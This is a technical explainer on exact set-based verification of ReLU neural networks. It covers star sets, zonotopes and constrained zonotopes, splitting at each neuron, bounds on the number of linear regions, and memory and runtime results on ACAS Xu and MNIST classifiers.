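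The neuron z1 is unstable, so the program cuts the diamond at u = 0. On the side where the neuron is on, u ≥ 0, or −u ≤ 0, so H = (−1, 0) and f = 0. Then HV = (−1, −1), and the new constraint is −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0. On the other side, the program adds the reverse inequality and sets the first row of the basis matrix to zero because the neuron is off.

| | z1 on | z1 off |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
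| Basis row for the first coordinate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Basis row for the second coordinate | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Constraint added to the four of the square | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 |

The star on the right is the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2), the same set that Fourier–Motzkin elimination produced earlier. With stars, the projection leaves the five inequalities unchanged and only requires writing two zeros.

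### Why the constraints do not move

In *Constrained zonotopes*, Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016) introduced a close relative of the star set in control theory. The constraints on its coefficients essentially repeat the halfspaces of the original polytope, so they acknowledge "cause for some healthy skepticism" about whether the new form gains anything. They answer that the constraints act on the coefficients instead of the points. A linear map changes the points but not the coefficients, so even a map that merges points, the worst case for a halfspace description, requires only a matrix multiplication.

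In a neural network, the coefficient polytope therefore stays in the few dimensions of the input while its image moves through the wide layers. Scott and colleagues describe the standard polytope computations as very computationally demanding and numerically unstable beyond about five dimensions. The coefficient polytope for ACAS Xu has five. To pass a star from one hidden layer to the next, the program multiplies a 50 × 50 matrix by six vectors, the centre and five basis vectors. That takes 15,000 multiplications, compared with 80,000 for a piece with 32 vertices, and the number doesn't grow as the star is cut.

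The coefficients also link the layers. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes the input set and all later sets as shadows, or projections, of a single higher-dimensional set, with each layer changing only the projection. If an LP finds coefficients that give an unsafe output, substituting them into the input star gives the input that causes it.

The star only postpones the conversion problem, because finding the inequalities of the image itself still requires eliminating the coefficients. *Constrained zonotopes* gives a conversion to halfspaces, but the computation it requires can become prohibitive, and *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024) describes existing exact methods as applicable only in low dimensions. Exact verification can avoid the problem because none of the five operations needs those inequalities.

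### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a star whose only constraints are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1. Its basis vectors are usually called generators, g₁, …, gₘ. Every box is a zonotope, with its midpoint as the centre and one generator along each dimension, half as long as the box's side in that dimension. An affine map turns a zonotope into another zonotope, so the diamond is also a zonotope, with generators (1, 1) and (1, −1).

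Finding the range of a neuron over a zonotope takes no LP. Suppose we want the largest value of h·x for some direction h. Substituting for x gives

h·x = h·c + α₁(h·g₁) + … + αₘ(h·gₘ).

Each coefficient appears in one term and can vary independently of the others, so we can maximize the terms one at a time. The best choice is αᵢ = 1 if h·gᵢ is positive and αᵢ = −1 if it is negative, and either way the term contributes |h·gᵢ|. Therefore

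max h·x = h·c + |h·g₁| + … + |h·gₘ|,

and the minimum is h·c minus the same sum. For the first coordinate of the diamond, h = (1, 0) and both products are 1, so the range is −2 to 2, the same as the LPs gave for z1. (The formula that Bak and colleagues print for the maximizing point adds ±vᵢ to the centre, where v is their name for the direction. It should add ±gᵢ.) With 50 neurons and five generators, all the ranges together take 250 absolute values and some additions, where a general star needs 100 LPs.

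This speed depends on the coefficients being independent, and a cut makes them dependent. A cut also destroys the zonotope's symmetry about its centre. If α lies in the box, −α does too, so a zonotope that contains c + Vα also contains its reflection through the centre, c − Vα. The half of the diamond with u ≥ 0 is a triangle, which is not symmetric about any point, so no choice of generators can represent it.

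Enclosing the triangle in a new zonotope would not help much, because zonotopes are symmetric and a symmetric set that contains a triangle has at least twice its area. The triangle has area 4 and the diamond has area 8, so any zonotope that contains the triangle is at least as large as the uncut diamond. A method that uses only zonotopes therefore has to over-approximate at almost every unstable neuron. Many verifiers over-approximate in this way. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), for example, encloses the output of each ReLU in a zonotope and describes the representation as a good balance between efficiency and expressivity.

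### Constrained zonotopes

Scott and colleagues fixed the zonotope's limitations differently, by keeping the box −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 and adding linear equations Aα = b. They proved that the resulting sets, called constrained zonotopes, are exactly the polytopes, so they can represent the same sets as stars whose linear constraints define a bounded set.

The two differ in how they record a cut. Raghuraman and Koeln (2020), in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, showed that cutting a zonotope with a halfspace takes exactly one new equation and one new coefficient, whose generator is zero. For the diamond and the condition u ≥ 0, their formula gives

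−α₁ − α₂ + α₃ = −1.

This means that α₁ + α₂ = 1 + α₃. Since α₃ lies between −1 and 1, the sum lies between 0 and 2, which is the correct half of the diamond. The new coefficient measures the distance to the cut and does not affect the point. It is a slack variable, a standard device in optimization for turning an inequality into an equation.

After 300 cuts, a star with five inputs would have five coefficients and 310 inequalities. The corresponding constrained zonotope would have 305 coefficients and 300 equations, plus the box bounds on its coefficients. Both describe the same five-dimensional family of points, and simplex solvers add slack variables to the star's inequalities anyway, so neither form has much advantage in size. Koller and colleagues write their constrained zonotopes with inequalities, which makes them stars whose coefficients also lie in a box.

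The literature on constrained zonotopes includes methods for shortening a set's description, which the star literature mostly lacks. Scott and colleagues enclose the set in a larger one with fewer generators and equations, while Raghuraman and Koeln look for a smaller set inside the original. Controllers that update their sets at every time step need such methods because the descriptions would otherwise grow without limit. The methods are much less useful in exact verification, since the shorter description generally represents a different set.

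### Costs of the representation

Most of the computation goes into solving LPs, and a star set needs as many of them as a halfspace description. Dropping every constraint except the box gives a quick bound, since it leaves a zonotope that contains the star. In the piece of the example network where both hidden neurons are on, the last neuron receives 2α₁ − 1, which lies between −3 and 1 if α₁ ranges from −1 to 1. The true range is −1 to 1, because the two cuts rule out negative values of α₁. Some programs compute the quick range first, because the LPs are unnecessary when it lies entirely on one side of zero. Here it includes values on both sides, so the LPs are still needed.

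Each LP also takes longer when there are more coefficients. In *NNV3*, a new version of a verification toolbox built around stars, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) also use stars for networks with uncertain weights. These stars have basis vectors for the perturbed weights as well as the inputs. They found that perturbing a wide layer, or several layers, substantially increased the stars' dimension and slowed the LPs in later layers. Similarly, if all 784 pixels of an MNIST image can vary, every LP has 784 unknowns before the first cut.

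Constraints also accumulate. Each cut adds one, and there is no quick way to detect that an older one has become redundant. In the example, the piece where all three neurons are on has seven constraints, four from the square and three from the cuts. Three of the seven are redundant, such as α₁ ≥ −1, which follows from α₁ ≥ 0.5. In the worst case that Tran and colleagues give, an ACAS Xu star has 310 constraints. That is manageable, and removing redundant constraints is worthwhile only if it saves more time in later LPs than the redundancy checks take.

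A star can also have more coefficients than it needs. The segment in the table above has two coefficients and five constraints, though one coefficient between −2 and 2 would be enough. Removing the extra coefficient would mean eliminating a variable, which stars are designed to avoid, and would break the link to the inputs a and b.

A star does not list its corners. The corners of the coefficient polytope map to points whose convex hull is the star, but a five-dimensional polytope with 310 sides can have up to 93,942 corners, and many of them may land in the interior of the image. If V is square and invertible, the volume of the star is |det V| times that of the coefficient polytope, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 for the diamond. This formula does not apply when V flattens the set, and computing the volume of a polytope exactly from its inequalities is in general #P-hard, at least as hard as counting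 the solutions of an NP problem. A star is therefore little help in finding what fraction of the outputs is unsafe. Drawing a two-dimensional view is easier, because the program can maximize in many directions and join the points it finds. This takes one LP per direction.

The union of two stars is also not always a star. For example, if a network has a single input t between −1 and 1 and the two outputs ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), its reachable set consists of two segments, one from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 1). A star with linear constraints is convex, so any single star that contains both segments also contains (0.5, 0.5), which the network never produces.

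Sometimes a merger would lose no outputs. In the example network, the segment where z1 is off is an edge of the triangle where z1 is on, so the triangle alone covers every output. The earlier polyhedron method could delete such a piece, because checking whether a set lies inside a polytope in halfspace form takes at most one LP per inequality. With stars, the larger set's inequalities are not available, and deciding whether one set contains another is coNP-hard even for two zonotopes. Deleting the segment would also discard the record of which inputs lead to it.

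*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) avoids the list of pieces by allowing some coefficients to take only the values −1 and 1. Each neuron has one of these binary coefficients, which records whether it is on or off. A network with n ReLUs becomes a single set with n binary coefficients, 4n ordinary ones and 3n equations. For ACAS Xu, which has 300 ReLUs, that is 300 binary coefficients, 1,200 ordinary ones and 900 equations. The description is compact, but testing whether the set is empty requires a mixed-integer program instead of an LP, so the solver has to search through the on/off choices. Star-based methods split the set when a neuron could be either on or off, and keep a separate star for each combination that occurs.

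## Splitting sets at each ReLU to get the exact output set

The affine part of a layer maps a star to a single star with one matrix multiplication. The ReLU may split a star in two, because it sets an unstable neuron's negative values to zero and leaves its positive values unchanged. Tran and colleagues' exact algorithm performs these splits one neuron at a time.

### The algorithm for one layer

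The algorithm takes a list of stars, which for the first layer contains only the input set. It does the following with each star:

1. Multiply the centre and the basis matrix by W, and add b to the centre.
2. Find the range of every neuron's input, using two LPs per neuron.
3. Go through the neurons in order. If the smallest value of neuron i is 0 or more, the neuron is always on, so leave the star as it is.
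4. If the largest value is 0 or less, the neuron is always off, so set entry i of the centre and row i of the basis matrix to zero.
5. If the neuron is unstable, make two copies of the star. Add the constraint xᵢ ≥ 0 to one copy and change nothing else. Add xᵢ ≤ 0 to the other, and set its entry i and row i to zero.

After a split, the algorithm applies the next neuron's ReLU to both copies, and it continues this way through the layer's last neuron. The stars that remain are the input to the next layer. A final layer without ReLU needs only step 1.

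Tran and colleagues compute the ranges once per incoming star, before the first split. This saves LPs, but the ranges can go out of date. Suppose a layer receives a single number t between −1 and 1 and computes ReLU(t − 0.5) and ReLU(−t − 0.5). Both neurons are unstable on this interval. After the first split produces a star with t ≥ 0.5, the second neuron is off throughout that star, because it is on only for t < −0.5. Its old range still includes positive values, so the algorithm splits the star again and creates an empty one. An empty star adds no points to the result, but it wastes time in later layers unless the program removes it, and the published pseudocode doesn't check for empty stars.

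In the bachelor's thesis *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Differing Layers*, Masara (2023) recomputes the neuron's range for each star just before splitting it. If that range contains both positive and negative values, neither half can be empty. Recomputing the range takes two more LPs for every star and neuron.

### Why the union is exact

Let ρᵢ be the function that replaces xᵢ with max(0, xᵢ) and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Applying ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρₙ in turn is the same as applying the ReLU to the whole layer, because each ρᵢ changes only xᵢ and the new value depends only on xᵢ. We want to prove that after i neurons, the union of the stars in the list equals the image of the incoming star under ρ₁, …, ρᵢ applied in turn.

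Before the first neuron, the list contains only the incoming star, so the claim holds. Now suppose that it holds after i − 1 neurons, and let Θ be any star in the list. Write Θ⁺ for the part with xᵢ ≥ 0 and Θ⁻ for the part with xᵢ ≤ 0. Together they make up Θ. On Θ⁺ the function ρᵢ changes nothing, and on Θ⁻ it acts as the linear map Mᵢ that sets coordinate i to zero. Therefore

ρᵢ(Θ) = Θ⁺ ∪ MᵢΘ⁻,

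and the algorithm stores exactly these two sets. (If the neuron is always on or always off, one of them already covers everything.) The image of a union is the union of the images, so the claim holds for the whole list after neuron i. The same reasoning carries it from one layer to the next. No output is missing, because every point of Θ lies in at least one of the two parts, and no output is spurious, because the network itself applies the same map to that part.

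Points with xᵢ = 0 lie in both parts. Tran and colleagues write the off case as xᵢ < 0 in their text, but their illustration uses xᵢ ≤ 0, and a star always includes its boundary because its constraints use ≤. The overlap causes no error because the on and off cases both give 0 there, so at worst two stars contain the same output.

Liu and colleagues derive the same union by treating a whole layer at once. Their teaching implementation loops over all 2ⁿ activation patterns of a layer with n neurons, as the early polyhedron method does.

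### The example network from start to finish

The first layer of the example network turns the input square into the diamond with coordinates u = a + b and v = a − b. Both range from −2 to 2, so both hidden neurons are unstable. Splitting at z1 and then at z2 gives four stars:

- With both neurons on, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).
- With only z1 on, the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0).
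- With only z2 on, the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2).
- With both off, the point (0, 0).

Each star still has two coefficients, a and b, and covers a quarter of the input square. Even the star whose output is a single point covers a triangle of inputs, where a + b ≤ 0 and a − b ≤ 0.

The last neuron receives z1 + z2 − 1. In terms of the inputs, this is 2a − 1 on the triangle, a + b − 1 on the first segment and a − b − 1 on the second. All three expressions range from −1 to 1, so each of these stars splits. At the point (0, 0) the neuron receives −1 and is off, so that star does not split, and the total is seven stars. Their constraints, besides the square's four, are as follows.

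| z1 | z2 | Last neuron | Added constraints | y as a function of the input | Values of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | a + b ≥ 0, a − b ≥ 0, 2a ≥ 1 | 2a − 1 | 0 to 1 |
| on | on | off | a + b ≥ 0, a − b ≥ 0, 2a ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | on | a + b ≥ 0, a − b ≤ 0, a + b ≥ 1 | a + b − 1 | 0 to 1 |
| on | off | off | a + b ≥ 0, a − b ≤ 0, a + b ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | on | a + b ≤ 0, a − b ≥ 0, a − b ≥ 1 | a − b − 1 | 0 to 1 |
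| off | on | off | a + b ≤ 0, a − b ≥ 0, a − b ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | off | a + b ≤ 0, a − b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reachable set is therefore exactly the interval from 0 to 1, a third of the range that the earlier over-approximation gave.

The algorithm ends with seven stars because each has its own region of inputs, even though a single interval could describe the outputs. The run computes the ranges once per incoming star, which takes 12 LPs, four in the first layer and eight in the second. Recomputing the ranges before each split would take 14 LPs and gain nothing here, since none of the stars is empty.

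### Worst-case bounds

Each neuron at most doubles the number of stars, so N neurons produce 2ᴺ stars in the worst case. Each split adds one constraint to each copy, so a star that starts with p constraints ends with at most p + N, which gives Tran and colleagues' bound of O(N) constraints per star. For the example network, the limits are eight stars and seven constraints per star. The run produced seven stars, six with seven constraints and one with six.

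The bound on the number of stars cannot be improved in general. If a layer applies the ReLU directly to the N coordinates of the cube [−1, 1]ᴺ, every combination of signs occurs, so all 2ᴺ stars are non-empty. Trained networks with few inputs usually produce far fewer stars.

### Processing the stars in parallel

The stars in a layer are independent, like the pieces in the earlier polyhedron method, so Tran and colleagues distribute them over several processor cores. Each core maps its star, finds the ranges and splits the star where needed, and the program then collects the results for the next layer. On one ACAS Xu network, using ten cores reduced the running time from 790 seconds to 80.

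Parallel processing helps little at the start, because the first layer receives only one star and a single core does all the work. At every layer, if one star splits many times, the other cores also have to wait for it before the next layer can begin. A program can avoid this wait by following each star to the output independently of the others.

### Other piecewise-linear functions

The same method works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. Suppose f(x) = mx + t for x between p and q. The algorithm restricts the star to p ≤ xᵢ ≤ q, multiplies entry i of the centre and row i of the basis matrix by m, and adds t to entry i of the centre. It does this for each piece that overlaps the neuron's input range. The ReLU has two pieces, with m = 0 and m = 1, and t = 0 in both.

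Besides the leaky ReLU, Antal and colleagues work out the exact split for three other functions, with adjustable thresholds and output values. In their common forms, the functions are:

| Function | Low inputs | Middle inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | γx for x ≤ 0 | – | x for x > 0 |
| Hard tanh | −1 for x < −1 | x for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 for x > 1 |
| Hard sigmoid | 0 for x ≤ −1 | (x + 1)/2 for −1 < x < 1 | 1 for x ≥ 1 |
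| Unit step | 0 for x < 0 | – | 1 for x ≥ 0 |

Hard tanh and hard sigmoid can split a star into three. Masara gives a worst case of 3ᴺ stars for N neurons, with up to 2N added constraints in each star, since the middle piece needs a lower and an upper limit. For 300 neurons, 3ᴺ is about 10¹⁴³, compared with about 10⁹⁰ for the ReLU. As with the ReLU, a neuron whose range stays within one piece causes no split.

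Some of these functions can also be rewritten with ReLUs. Hard tanh, for example, equals ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. The two ReLUs have four on/off combinations, but the second cannot be on while the first is off, so the same three cases remain.

Max pooling, which image networks use to shrink an image, replaces each small block of values with the largest one. Liu and colleagues express the maximum of two numbers as

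max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

and obtain the maximum of a larger block by repeating this. For a block of four values, that takes three ReLUs and up to eight stars. Splitting directly by which value is largest takes at most four. The star for x₁, for instance, gets the constraints x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≥ x₃ and x₁ ≥ x₄, and its output is x₁. Average pooling is an affine map and causes no splits at all.

The unit step needs more care than the others because it jumps at x = 0. Its value there is 1, but a star for the low piece includes the boundary and so also assigns it the value 0. This can add outputs that the network never produces. The method is still sound, but a violation that occurs only on the boundary may not be real.

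Masara's pseudocode has a more serious problem at the same point. It assigns only the lower output when the largest value of xᵢ equals the threshold, although her definition gives the upper output at the threshold. If y from the example network were fed into a unit step at 0, the four of the seven stars with y = 0 throughout should give 1, but the pseudocode would give 0. The accompanying text correctly assigns only the lower output when the largest value is strictly below the threshold.

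### Why sigmoid and tanh have no exact version

The ordinary sigmoid and tanh functions are curved, so they have no straight pieces on which to split. For a single neuron this would not matter, since both functions are increasing and map an interval to an interval. The difficulty appears when several neurons depend on the same input. If t ranges from −1 to 1 and two neurons compute r = tanh(t) and s = tanh(2t), their outputs satisfy

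s = 2r / (1 + r²).

The reachable set is a curve that contains no straight segment. Any polytope inside it is a single point, so no finite union of polytopes, and hence of stars, can equal the curve. A star-based method can at best enclose it.

Masara chose hard tanh and hard sigmoid partly for this reason. But a proof for a network with hard tanh does not carry over to one with tanh, even if the weights are the same. The two functions differ by up to 0.24 at each neuron, and later layers can amplify the difference.

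### Tests of the exact split

Antal and colleagues implemented the splits in HyPro, a C++ library for computing with sets, and allowed up to 48 hours per run. They tested a thermostat controller with two hidden layers of ten neurons and a final unit step that outputs 15 to heat and 0 to stop. Its inputs are the temperature and whether the heater is on. When the heater is on and the temperature is between 22 and 23 degrees, the controller should switch the heater off, but two of the output stars had the value 15.

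Masara lists the 15 inequalities that constrain these two stars. With the heater on, they reduce to temperatures from 22 to 22.004 degrees for one star and from 22.004 to about 22.113 for the other. The controller therefore fails only in the lowest ninth of the interval.

Another test checked whether a network that classifies sonar echoes as coming from rock or metal keeps the same classification when every input can change by up to δ. The network has 60 inputs, 60 hidden ReLUs, and a hard sigmoid followed by a unit step at the output.

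For δ = 0.01, the exact method settled all four cases, proving two and refuting two, while an over-approximation with a single star per layer settled one. The slowest case took the exact method 206 seconds, but only 1.3 seconds with δ = 0.001. A smaller box usually leaves fewer neurons unstable, so it causes fewer splits.

Results on eight drone controllers with ReLUs also show that the number of neurons is a poor guide to running time. The exact method timed out on one property for a network with 192 hidden neurons, but took 103 seconds on the other property for a network with 384. Across all 16 instances, it proved nine, finished analysing three without proving them, and timed out on four. The single-star over-approximation proved none.

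On ACAS Xu, the exact method proved property 1 for all 45 networks, including the four that Katz and colleagues' solver had left undecided. It also proved properties 3 and 4 for all 42 networks tested. For property 2, it reported violations in 31 networks, proofs for two (3-3 and 4-2) and timeouts on three. Katz and colleagues reported counterexamples in 35 of the same 36 networks, so at least one network has both a proof and a reported counterexample. Unless the two groups encoded the property differently, one of those results is wrong. Running the network on the reported counterexample would show which. The induction argument cannot, because it applies to the algorithm in exact arithmetic and not to a particular program.

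## How many pieces there are and what they cost in memory

Trained networks with few inputs produce far fewer stars than the worst case of 2ᴺ for N neurons. All the neurons in a layer depend on the same few inputs, so most combinations of on and off neurons are impossible.

### Regions of a single layer

A first-layer neuron switches between on and off along a hyperplane in input space. With two inputs the hyperplanes are lines, and three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, one fewer than the 2³ = 8 on/off combinations of three neurons. Two crossing lines make four regions. They divide a third line into at most three pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two, which gives at most 4 + 3 = 7.

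The same argument works in d dimensions. A new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, and it cuts as many regions as the older hyperplanes mark out on it. If r(n, d) is the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make, then

r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1).

The solution is

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n hyperplanes. Thomas Zaslavsky proved in 1975 that an arrangement reaches this maximum exactly when the hyperplanes are in general position, which roughly means that small shifts do not change the number of regions.

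An ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons in its first layer and five inputs, so the bound is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936,

compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, conceivable patterns. When n is much larger than d, the sum grows roughly like nᵈ/d!. When n is at most d, it equals 2ⁿ and the input dimension rules nothing out.

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) uses this count to show that, for a fixed input dimension d, a network with one hidden layer can be verified in time polynomial in the number of neurons. The algorithm visits every region and solves LPs there. The bound on its running time grows like the number of neurons to the power d + 2, multiplied by the time needed to solve an LP. With five inputs, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the bound by at least 128.

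### How depth multiplies regions

Within one region of the first layer, that layer's output is affine in the input, so the second layer's neurons also switch along hyperplanes there, though these bend where they cross into another region. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) uses this to derive a recurrence for the number of regions. The number after a layer is the sum, over all regions that existed before it, of the number of parts into which the new hyperplanes cut each region. If every layer cuts every region into at least C parts, there are at least Cᵏ regions after k layers. This condition is strong because a hyperplane can miss a small region entirely.

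For an upper bound, assume that every layer cuts every region as often as possible. The six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network then give 2,369,936⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸ regions. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, tightened this product by taking into account that neurons that are off flatten the set. If only m neurons of a layer are on, the layer's output has at most m dimensions, and later layers can cut it in fewer ways. Their bound is the sum of the products

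C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L),

where nᵢ is the width of layer i, and each jᵢ runs from 0 up to the smallest of d, nᵢ and the values nₖ − jₖ of all earlier layers k.

The small example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. The simple product gives 4 × 2 = 8. In the refined bound, j₁ = 0 contributes 2, j₁ = 1 contributes 4, and j₁ = 2 contributes 1, because the set is then a single point and cannot be split. The total is 7, the same as the number of stars the splitting algorithm produced.

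The refinement makes no difference for ACAS Xu, because each layer has 50 neurons and j is at most 5, so nₖ − jₖ is always at least 45 and the limit stays at 5. The refinement matters more when an early layer is narrow compared with the input. For an image network with 22 hidden neurons, the bound is 9,109 regions if the first layer has four neurons and the second has 18, but 4,192,510 if the order is reversed. Serra and colleagues also trained small MNIST networks with 22 neurons in two layers, counted their regions exactly, and found a similar asymmetry.

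### Networks built to have many regions

*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) showed that deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons, which upper bounds alone cannot show. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) strengthened the result in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* with a construction that folds the input space.

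With one input x, three neurons can compute the zigzag

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2),

which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again as x goes from 0 to 3. If a neuron in the next layer switches at the value 0.5, it switches at x = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so one neuron makes three cuts. A second zigzag would fold the already folded line, and so on. (The formula in the paper puts the bends half a unit apart instead of one, which makes the zigzag smaller but leaves the number of folds unchanged.)

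With d inputs, the construction divides the n neurons of a layer into d groups of p = ⌊n/d⌋ and folds each coordinate p times. The layer maps pᵈ separate cubes onto one, so any regions that later layers create in that cube appear in all pᵈ copies. For ACAS Xu, p = 10, so each of the first five layers multiplies the count by 100,000. The last layer contributes 2,369,936 regions per copy, for a total of 2.4 × 10³¹. Serra and colleagues added one more fold per coordinate, raising the total to 2.6 × 10³². The largest possible count for a network of this shape therefore lies between 2.6 × 10³² and 1.8 × 10³⁸.

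*A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) gives explicit formulas for the folding network's layers and describes the number of regions as growing polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. This holds when the input dimension is small and fixed. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer of N neurons can produce 2ᴺ regions, and Serra and colleagues proved that spreading the same neurons evenly over several layers always gives a smaller maximum.

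### Why typical networks have far fewer

The folding construction needs carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick, in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied random weights and biases instead. They proved that the expected number of regions in a cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(TN)ᵈ / d!

for N ≥ d. Here N is the total number of neurons, and T depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how tightly the biases cluster. Apart from its possible effect on T, depth does not matter.

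The theorem assumes that the weights have a continuous distribution, and that the biases have one with bounded density even when all the other parameters are known. The neurons' gradients must not be too large on average, and no two connections may share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks. The cube must also exceed a minimum size. Even the smallest cube overlaps at least one region, so no bound proportional to volume could hold for all cubes.

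The case of one input shows why depth has so little effect. A new region begins wherever a neuron's input crosses zero. A neuron can create many regions only if its input crosses zero many times, which requires steep slopes or precise coordination between the weights. Random weights rarely provide either, so each neuron's input crosses zero about once, and a line passes through roughly N regions in a network of N neurons. In d dimensions, a similar argument gives about Nᵈ/d! regions, the same as for a single layer of N neurons. For ACAS Xu, with 300 neurons and 5 inputs, that is 300⁵/120, or about 20 billion.

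Training could in principle increase T, so the theorem gives no guarantee for trained networks. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions during training. On two-dimensional slices of MNIST's input space, the count started near N²/2, fell slightly and then recovered. Along a line, a network with three layers of 32 neurons had about 96 regions, or about one per neuron. The count rose only slightly even when they replaced some labels with random ones, which the network had to memorize. These experiments cover only lines and planes, not five-dimensional boxes.

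More recent estimates are also far below the theoretical maximum. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates about 4,400 regions for networks with two layers of 128 neurons, where the maximum is 6.6 × 10⁷, and about 7,060 for networks with four such layers, where it is 4.4 × 10¹⁵. If these estimates come from sampled inputs, they miss regions that no sample hits, so the true counts may be higher. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts regions exactly, but only along lines, and divides each count by the maximum for one input, which is the product of nᵢ + 1 over all layers. For five layers of 32 neurons, that maximum is 33⁵, or about 39 million, whereas assuming one crossing per neuron gives about 160.

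The number of pieces for a given network probably can't be calculated quickly in advance. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. For such networks, it is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count well. With two or more hidden layers, under common complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count even to within an exponential factor if regions are defined by the function the network computes. Exact set propagation defines them by activation pattern, which never gives a smaller count.

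### Only regions that meet the input set count

Most of these theorems count regions over the whole input space. Verification only has to handle the regions that overlap the input set, and there may be very few. The figures for ACAS Xu compare as follows.

| Count for five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons | Number |
|---|---|
| All on/off patterns | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Upper bound on linear regions | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
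| Regions in the best folding construction | 2.6 × 10³² |
| Rough average for random weights | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Output stars for network 2-8 on the property 3 input box | 421 |

The last figure comes from Tran and colleagues. Property 3 confines the intruder to a narrow range of distances and angles, so most neurons' hyperplanes probably miss this small box. If ten of the 50 neurons in the first layer are unstable over the box, that layer produces at most 638 regions instead of 2,369,936.

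*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) plots the effect in two dimensions. A trained network with one layer of 20 neurons could have up to 211 regions in the plane. It has 91 in the square [−1, 1]² and eight in a smaller box inside it. A second network, with layers of ten and five neurons, has 41 regions in the square and six in the smaller box.

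If regions are spread evenly, their number is proportional to the volume of the input set. Halving every side of a five-dimensional box would then divide the count by about 32, until only a few regions are left. Large boxes take more computation. Property 1 of ACAS Xu allows the intruder to approach from any angle, and *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* attributes its exact method being slower there than ReluVal, a verifier that bounds outputs with intervals, to the large number of regions.

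Fixing an input also helps because it lowers d, the number of inputs that vary. Property 4 fixes the relative heading at 0 and leaves four inputs free, so the bound for the first layer falls from 2,369,936 to 251,176.

Max pooling can create pieces faster than ReLUs. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) gives a worst case in which each output pixel multiplies the number of stars by the size of its pooling block. With 2 × 2 blocks and a single-channel output of 12 × 12 pixels, one star could become 4¹⁴⁴, or about 10⁸⁷. But a block causes a split only if more than one of its pixels can be the largest. In the paper's example, one pixel of a 4 × 4 image varies, and only one of the four blocks has two candidates for the largest pixel, so the layer produces two stars.

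### Memory for ACAS Xu

An output star of an ACAS Xu network has five coefficients and at most 310 constraints, ten from the input box and up to one from each of the 300 neurons. Each constraint has a multiplier for each coefficient and a right-hand side, so the constraints take up at most 310 × 6 = 1,860 numbers. The centre and basis matrix of the five outputs add 30. At eight bytes per double-precision number, a star takes up at most 15,120 bytes, or about 15 kB.

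For 338,600 stars, a number that comes up in path enumeration on ACAS Xu, the total memory is at most 5.1 GB. Actual use is usually much lower because only unstable neurons add constraints. For example, a star that has gone through 40 splits has 50 constraints and takes up less than 3 kB. But stars between hidden layers have 50 coordinates instead of five, which adds about 2 kB per star, and a program that works layer by layer must store all the stars of a layer at once. The machine that Tran and colleagues used for ACAS Xu had 384 GB of memory, enough for about 25 million stars of the maximum size, so a computation is likely to run out of time before it runs out of memory.

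A program could also store only the activation patterns, because a pattern and the network's weights together determine all of a star's constraints and its output map. A pattern of 300 bits fits in 38 bytes, so 338,600 of them take about 13 MB. The program would then have to recompute a star each time it uses one.

### The 2019 test on image classifiers

Memory becomes a more serious limit when hundreds of inputs vary. Tran and colleagues tested five MNIST classifiers on an image of the digit one, letting each of its 784 pixels change by up to δ. They searched for the largest δ, to within 0.0001, at which they could prove that the classification stays the same.

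| Hidden layers | Neurons | Largest δ proved, one approximate star per layer | Largest δ proved, exact stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0048 | 0.0058 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0101 | Timed out |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0089 | Timed out |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | Timed out |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | Timed out |

On the smallest network, the exact method verified a perturbation about 20 percent larger than the approximate method did. It ran out of memory above 0.0058, so the network's true limit may be higher. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0058 is about 1.5 grey levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. On the other four networks, the exact method reached the one-hour time limit without a result.

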